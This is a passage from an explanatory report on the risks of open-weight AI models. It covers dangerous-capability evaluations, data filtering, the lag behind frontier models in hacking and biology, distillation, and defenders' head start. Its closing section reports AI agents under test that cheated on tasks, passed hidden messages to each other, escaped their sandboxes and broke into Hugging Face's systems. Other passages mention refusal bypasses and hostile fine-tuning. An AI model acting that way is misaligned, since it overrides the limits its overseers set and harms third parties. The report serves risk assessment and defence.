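In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. The model practised on 264 hacking puzzles from school and university competitions and others of mixed difficulty, and then attempted professional ones it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, and more training in hacking didn't fix them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published source code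 for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but on a live system so many would attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

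The comparison was uneven because the other open models got neither the extra training nor the same tools. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the case that its release added little. The comparison also didn't measure how dangerous those other models could become. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provided some check.

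The cybersecurity result is now a poor guide to what AI can do. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A committee can reuse their method, but their scores don't apply to a model released a year later.

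### Inkling, and tests that come after release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company used three kinds of test:

- **Its own evaluations.** These covered knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to apply it, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages that included images and audio.
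- **Tests by outsiders before release.** Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself.
- **Further training.** The company made versions that complied with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests.

The versions without refusals did about as well as existing open-weight models, and the outside testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase the risk. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

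It also wrote that finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". A model can match the best existing one on every test and still make harm easier, for example because it runs on cheaper hardware, accepts photographs or is simpler to adapt. Photographs could matter in a laboratory, where a beginner may be unable to describe what has gone wrong. The company says it considered these possibilities for Inkling. The post calls the results "comparable" but gives no scores, so a reader can't check how close they were. The company's further training also seems to have been a milder test than OpenAI's, since it describes training the model to comply but not to become more skilled in biology or hacking.

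For some models, the public evidence comes from government testers. CAISI, the United States government's centre for AI standards, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the same month that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model's weights. CAISI tested skills including hacking and science, and found that the model was the most capable from China at the time but behind the leading American ones. Defenders can treat such a result as a warning, and later committees can use it as a baseline, but it comes too late to affect the release.

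There is sometimes a short window for testing a model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released. Eleven days is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough for a serious attempt at further training, which also needs access that only the developer can give before the weights are published.

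### Models with fewer than ten billion parameters

All these models are far larger than anything the university team's recipe would produce, and there is less evidence on small models. OpenAI also released a 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger one.

The most useful figures come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote the questions to be harmless but close to the knowledge that someone would need for a biological weapon. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%. After training on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, a model scored about 50%, the same as someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest.

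By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this training took 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would cost about $47,000 at the round figures used earlier. So a mid-size model can learn a fair amount of relevant biology on a budget far below $1.5 million, without anyone intending it to. O'Brien and colleagues weren't trying to match the best models of that size. They stopped training when the model reached 50% and used the rest of their computing for other experiments.

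*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studied models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the dangerous ability hidden by refusals grew with model size.

A cheap test may be enough for hobby-scale models. Wallace and colleagues note that a good score on their hacking tests doesn't prove a model dangerous, but a poor one strongly indicates that it lacks skills it would need. The same is true of knowledge questions. Suppose the team gives its chatbot 1,000 four-way questions. Guessing would score between about 22% and 28% in 95 tests out of 100. If the chatbot stays in that range after the team has put worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuned it on ordinary biology, an expensive laboratory study would be a waste. The examples matter because small models often fail by answering in the wrong format, as the tests of AI agents in post-training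 showed.

A score of 40% would mean that the cheap test had failed to rule out danger, not that the chatbot was dangerous. The team should then compare its model with a downloadable one of similar size and ask a specialist to look at longer answers. It should also test the largest model that its recipe can sensibly produce, because a user with $47,000 could turn up the settings and train a model beyond hobby scale.

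### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model can answer questions about biology without helping anyone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give novices that help. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

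The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

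| Measure | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance. The other results suggest some benefit: people with language models did better in four of the five tasks and finished growing their cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

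So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 6.6% from one of 13.2%. The result makes a very large effect on typical tasks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

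Records of what people did help explain the outcome. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did badly at assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice couldn't spot. Four in ten people in the language-model group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how a skilled person handles a dish of cells.

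This result is fairly reassuring about weaker models. If the best systems of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most, a GPT-2 grade chatbot that invents facts would presumably give the same people less. But the result can't be extended to stronger models. A near-frontier open-weight model of late 2026 may be better than anything the participants had, and people have had another year to learn how to use such models. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

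The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. It may have been easier or harder than a real attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But they couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, both of which a determined attacker would do.

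### Narrow models trained on biological data

Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold are still the main exception to judging danger by size, because even a modest amount of computing can matter for them. AlphaFold's 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would cost about $200 at the round figures, if the chips ran as efficiently as they do for a language model. That price excludes the experiments, the expertise and above all the data, which scientists spent decades collecting. Specialist data is therefore likely to be a bigger bottleneck than chips, so an assessor should first check what data the model was trained on and whether others can get it.

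The tests described so far are a poor fit for such models. A model that takes in a sequence and returns a structure can't answer multiple-choice questions, and a refusal rate would be meaningless for it. Specialists would have to judge what its outputs allow a user to do, and compare them with the outputs of existing scientific software. The most plausible user in the threat model also becomes a trained scientist, because somebody has to turn a design into a physical product. A trial with novices would therefore miss most of the effect.

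General assistants with specialist training fall in between. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task that the general models in their trial often failed.

If the team's recipe used biological data instead of text, the team could no longer rely on the recipe's similarity to nanochat when deciding whether to publish. It would need advice from biosecurity specialists before publishing either the model or the recipe.

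### Leaving dangerous text out

A developer could also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Thinking Machines suggests this might work in biology because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. A program searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. In one version, they dropped every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the collection. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The models trained on the filtered text learned much less of the material that WMDP-Bio tests, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

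The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier methods tried to remove knowledge after training, and the best of them withstand only several hundred steps, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. The computing for a 10,000-step attack would cost only about $26 at the round figures, and the attacker's main obstacle is finding that much relevant text.

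The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, even though the classifier added less than 1% to the number of operations. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $8,600, compared with roughly $47,000 for training one model. A later developer can reuse the published code but still has to process its own text.

A major weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding other defences, but none withstood attacks that combined supplied documents with further training. So filtering is most effective against someone who has neither the documents nor the skill to find them.

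Data filtering has also failed in practice. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A likely explanation is that halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a similar pattern across studies, in which filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general habits such as rudeness. Filtering may not work for hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls data filtering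 more robust than the alternatives but describes the protection of open-weight models as immature overall.

Filtering the training data protects a finished model, but the team is publishing a training recipe, and anyone who trains from scratch can leave the filter out. Filtered data would still be a sensible default, since most users will never change it, but it would not stop someone who wants the removed material.

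### How a test can mislead

The most common error is to report that a model can't do something without trying hard enough to make it succeed. Even OpenAI, with some of the best training methods in the world, may have underestimated gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among the reasons, and they didn't try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the report also states how much money, time and expertise went into raising it.

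The tests are also stand-ins for the harm itself. Nobody can ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so researchers use harmless questions, puzzles and viruses. The gap between the models' strong results on biology tests and the novices' results in the laboratory suggests that a high score may overstate the danger. A score may also understate the danger if an attacker has better tools than the tester, or if the test leaves out the step that the model is best at. Committees should be especially careful with small differences, because the margin of error on some of OpenAI's tests was several percentage points, as large as the gaps between models that would decide whether a release adds anything.

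Most developers of open models give committees even less information. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four kinds of evaluation suited to the risks of open weights. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

A missing report weakens every comparison that uses the model as a baseline, though it doesn't make the model dangerous, and outsiders can still test the model if its weights are public. Suppose a committee spends $100,000 trying to find the worst that a new model can do, then compares the result with the published scores of an older model that nobody has tested this way. The new model will look like a bigger advance than it is. To avoid this, the committee has to give the older model the same further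 training and tools, and record both results with their dates.

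## Measuring how far downloadable models trail the frontier

Dated test results also let a committee measure the open-weight lag. It takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a subtraction:

> lag = D − T

Here D is the day the open model came out, and T is the earliest day any closed model reached the same score. For example, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By the same method, the university team's GPT-2-grade chatbot is about seven years behind.

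The measured lag depends on which dates are compared. Developers can use their own models before releasing them, so the real closed frontier may be ahead of the public one. An open model can also be announced before its weights are released. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, outside testing delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, so counting from the announcement would make the lag two weeks shorter.

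A lag also shows only how long ago closed models had the abilities that people can download today, not how soon people will be able to download what closed models do now. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model passes the same score. The scores are usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass several of these scores, in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was the first open model to pass them, 4.3 months later. The average can't include scores that no open model has passed yet, and some of those may remain unmatched for a long time.

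### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require someone with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

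| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| 32-step attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI summarizes this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open models released from January to September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models, so its lag there was more than seven months.

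The same run cost about $85 with either Opus model, and an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for that price. Repeated runs help a lot if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such records whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track during a long task. The costs are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers.

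AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also treats the network result as weaker evidence, because there are fewer networks than narrow tasks, and the networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The biggest limitation is the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched, which came out by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and its study can't show how long open models would take to repeat them.

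### The test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI provided a partial answer later in July, when they tested Kimi K3 on the same network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

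| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is one in ten, the model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so an attacker could still use it against a network as poorly defended as the one in these runs.

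The testers called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, they could run only a few tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the filters on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do, while Kimi K3 attempted everything they asked. For someone seeking to misuse a model without special access, Kimi K3 may be more useful than a much stronger model that blocks the request.

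### One model with several lags

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known weaknesses but trailed both at building exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for ExploitBench, where in 410 attempts GLM-5.3 built 50 full exploits and Mythos Preview built 56. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combines several hacking tests into one index. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attacks with several dependent stages.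 Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

| Task | Lag of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Finding known weaknesses (Z.ai's figures) | None |
| Building full exploits for V8 (Anthropic's figures) | Four to five months |
| Index of hacking tests (Lee and Barry) | Six to seven months |
| Attacks with several dependent stages (Irregular) | About eight months, if GPT-5.2 is the right match |

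A developer can close a gap in one skill by training for it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities, and the model trails the frontier least at finding known weaknesses.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 98% of the time completes the whole task in 52% of runs, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 19%. The Romanian report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (Mediafax, 2026) describes tests by the evaluation company Vals in which a DeepSeek model met 73% of all objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

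Public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks that anyone can read and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some developers have probably trained on the public questions or on very similar ones. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws planted in open-source code and found that the model had drawn on memorized code in roughly 80% of them. Closed models do this too. Some of the lag on private benchmarks may come from the testing itself, since testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

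CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has an example of each problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On a coding test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, so that test is too easy to measure a lag.

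Two small tests by security firms in late 2026 gave conflicting results. A Security hid flaws in purpose-built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, more than any of the five closed models tested, which included none from Anthropic. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, the models had to adapt a working exploit to a realistic web server. Claude Mythos 5.1 took three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol a little over six. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro never completed the first step. The results may differ because adapting an exploit is a longer task than finding a planted flaw, but Hacktron's result is a single case.

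### Months and ability

A constant lag in months can go with a growing gap in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a hacking task models can handle, in terms of the time a human would need. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by 5.7 months as well, so they could handle tasks about half as long. In general:

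> open ability ÷ closed ability = 2<sup>−(lag ÷ doubling time)</sup>

When the best closed models can handle three-hour tasks, open models can handle tasks of an hour and a half. Two doublings later, closed models can handle 12-hour tasks and open models can handle six-hour tasks. Open models still trail by 5.7 months, but the difference in task length has grown from an hour and a half to six hours.

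If progress speeds up, open models can lose ground in relative terms too, even while their lag in months shrinks, as AISI found it had. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months, so a lag of eight months leaves open models at 57% of the closed level. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a lag of five and a half months leaves them at 51%.

A growing gap between open and frontier models doesn't make an open model that can carry out a six-hour attack any less dangerous, and neither does the lead that large training budgets give. The gap matters mainly to defenders, because it shows how much better their tools could be than an attacker's.

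### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI tracks how far downloadable models trail the frontier on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. Since January 2026, the average has been four months, or 8 points. Scores for single models are much less certain than these averages suggest. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159, and that 11-point range is wider than the average lag.

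Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag of about seven months for visual reasoning, based on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's figures, from a different index, also vary by model. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was the best open US model, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

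Researchers disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while *How far behind are open models* finds that the general lag has grown since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. They used different tests, so both could be right. A committee could reasonably assume a lag of three to six months for a general-purpose model, but for a specific danger it should use a lag measured on that danger. The lag in biology may be quite different, and AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other fields.

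### What distillation passes on

Open developers have several ways to catch up, including published research and talented staff. Distillation causes the most argument. When the teacher is a closed model, it works like this:

1. The developer collects prompts in areas where its own model, the student, is weak.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If the teacher is working as an agent, these include the commands it ran and how it recovered from errors.
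3. It discards bad answers. This is easy with code, which either passes its tests or doesn't.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
5. It tests the student, writes more prompts where it still fails, and repeats the process.

A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contains more information than the text it generates. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text.

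In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, using more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that over 3.4 million of those exchanges came from Moonshot AI. If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion used for the eight-billion-parameter model priced earlier. Distillation on this scale can greatly improve a capable student model, but the developer still has to pretrain that model.

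The accusations grew after Kimi K3 came out. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 and built a platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He called the lawful use of distillation for small, efficient models important to open innovation, and did not object to the technique itself.

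Chinese officials had earlier called such accusations groundless. Moonshot AI had not commented by 23 July, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). The article also reports a doubt about the timing, because by its account Fable had been public for only 15 days when Kimi K3 appeared. Raschka's figures put Fable's release in early June, however, which would make the gap about five weeks. Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. The public evidence is mostly that Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. That suggests the training data included text written by Claude, but this text could have come from web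 pages, where it is common.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers gets few on that subject. If this is right, a company that blocks a dangerous topic also keeps it out of models distilled from its own.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern well. CAISI found that it matched a model four months older in hacking and one six months older overall, so it lagged less in hacking. But nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 learned from Claude, so it isn't a clean test of the pattern. Kimi K3's weakness could also have a simpler cause. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, now at Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot AI tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of broader skill.

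A direct experiment would be to train two copies of the same student model on one teacher's answers, leaving the answers about hacking out of one copy's training set, and compare the results. Even if blocking those answers worked, it would probably only delay a determined developer. GLM-5.2 built no full exploits on ExploitBench, but about two months later its successor, which Z.ai had trained directly on hacking, built 50.

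### Running a downloaded model

The lag ends when the weights appear online, but most people can't run the largest models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and all of them have to be in memory even if the model uses only some for each token. At one byte per parameter, that takes 2,800 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves this, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | Memory at half a byte | What can hold the smaller version |
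|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each, $72 an hour |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, 320 billion parameters | 320 GB | 160 GB | Three H100s, $9 an hour |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 30 GB | 15 GB | One good consumer graphics card |

These figures use the earlier price of $3 per GPU-hour and leave little memory for the text the model is working on. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. CAISI used Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips for GLM-5.2. Renting three servers to run Kimi K3 would cost about $1,700 for a day or $52,000 for a month. An organised criminal group could afford either, but setting up a model across 24 chips takes skill that most novices lack.

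A smaller model may be enough. A personal blog post, *a year to fix security*, claims that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. At $9 an hour, that costs about $6,500 a month, so occasional use is more realistic for an individual. A user can also pay by the token instead of renting chips. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 Flash combine two known flaws into a working browser exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human time, though the people involved were experts.

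Models that run on consumer machines reach similar abilities later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's general level by April 2026, so a model for home use would match it by about April 2027 if that pattern held. The tenfold yearly fall in model size that Puri measured suggests a later date of spring 2028, because shrinking a model from 2.8 trillion parameters to 40 billion, about the most such a card can hold, would take 1.8 years from July 2026. Neither estimate covers hacking specifically, and the ability to carry out long attacks may be harder to fit into a small model than the ability to answer exam questions.

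### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) declared this head start over in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, because GLM-5.3 could build exploits similar to Mythos Preview's and simple techniques got past its refusals in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

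Defenders did use the time. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a paper on 13 large American firms with access to Mythos Preview estimated that access raised the number of flaws each firm disclosed from 29 a month to about 65, an increase of about 120%. That estimate compares them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws.

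After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Suppose finding the flaw and writing the fix take two months, and a hospital needs another six to update its systems. If downloadable models trail the frontier by five months, the hospital is exposed for three. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that defenders benefit from open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

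Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For such flaws, defenders have only the time between when a fix is published and when users get the update, however far downloadable models trail the frontier.

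Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if downloadable models still trail the frontier by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, one could break into the same network between January and April 2027. The network had no human defenders, one of its routers was misconfigured in the attacker's favour, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. Companies with a good security team should be harder to break into, but many companies have weaker defences than the simulated network.

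## Weighing the spread of open models against frontier development

Defenders get a head start because closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability months before anyone can download it. The same order of events underlies a common argument that cheap modest models make no difference to the danger at the frontier:

1. New dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models.
2. Modest models lack those abilities when they first appear.
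3. A model that lacks an ability can't give it to anyone, and can't remove it from the models that have it.
4. So cheap training of modest models neither causes the danger at the frontier nor relieves it.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a modest model. A GPT-2 grade chatbot has none of the abilities that worry people about frontier models, while a near-frontier open-weight model lacks a new ability only until it catches up. The first premise also has exceptions. AlphaFold was not a large model, and according to its developer's figures, GLM-5.3 did not lag behind frontier models in finding known software weaknesses.

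The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. The third premise is about who has an ability, but a modest model can affect frontier development without having any dangerous abilities. Researchers can discover a training method on a tiny model and then use it on a huge one, or use an open model to study how models misbehave.

People who argue this way often also claim that "anyone can build one" is no reason to relax oversight of frontier developers, and that safety findings on small models may not hold for large ones. Both claims need evidence of their own.

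### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires attacking a piece of software and retrieving a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure what its models could do.

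Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. Without being told to, they found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service, then found a way onto the internet and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

The behaviour began in training, well before the test. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It also found that the training then reinforced the cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several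 warnings.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI built for internal use only. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

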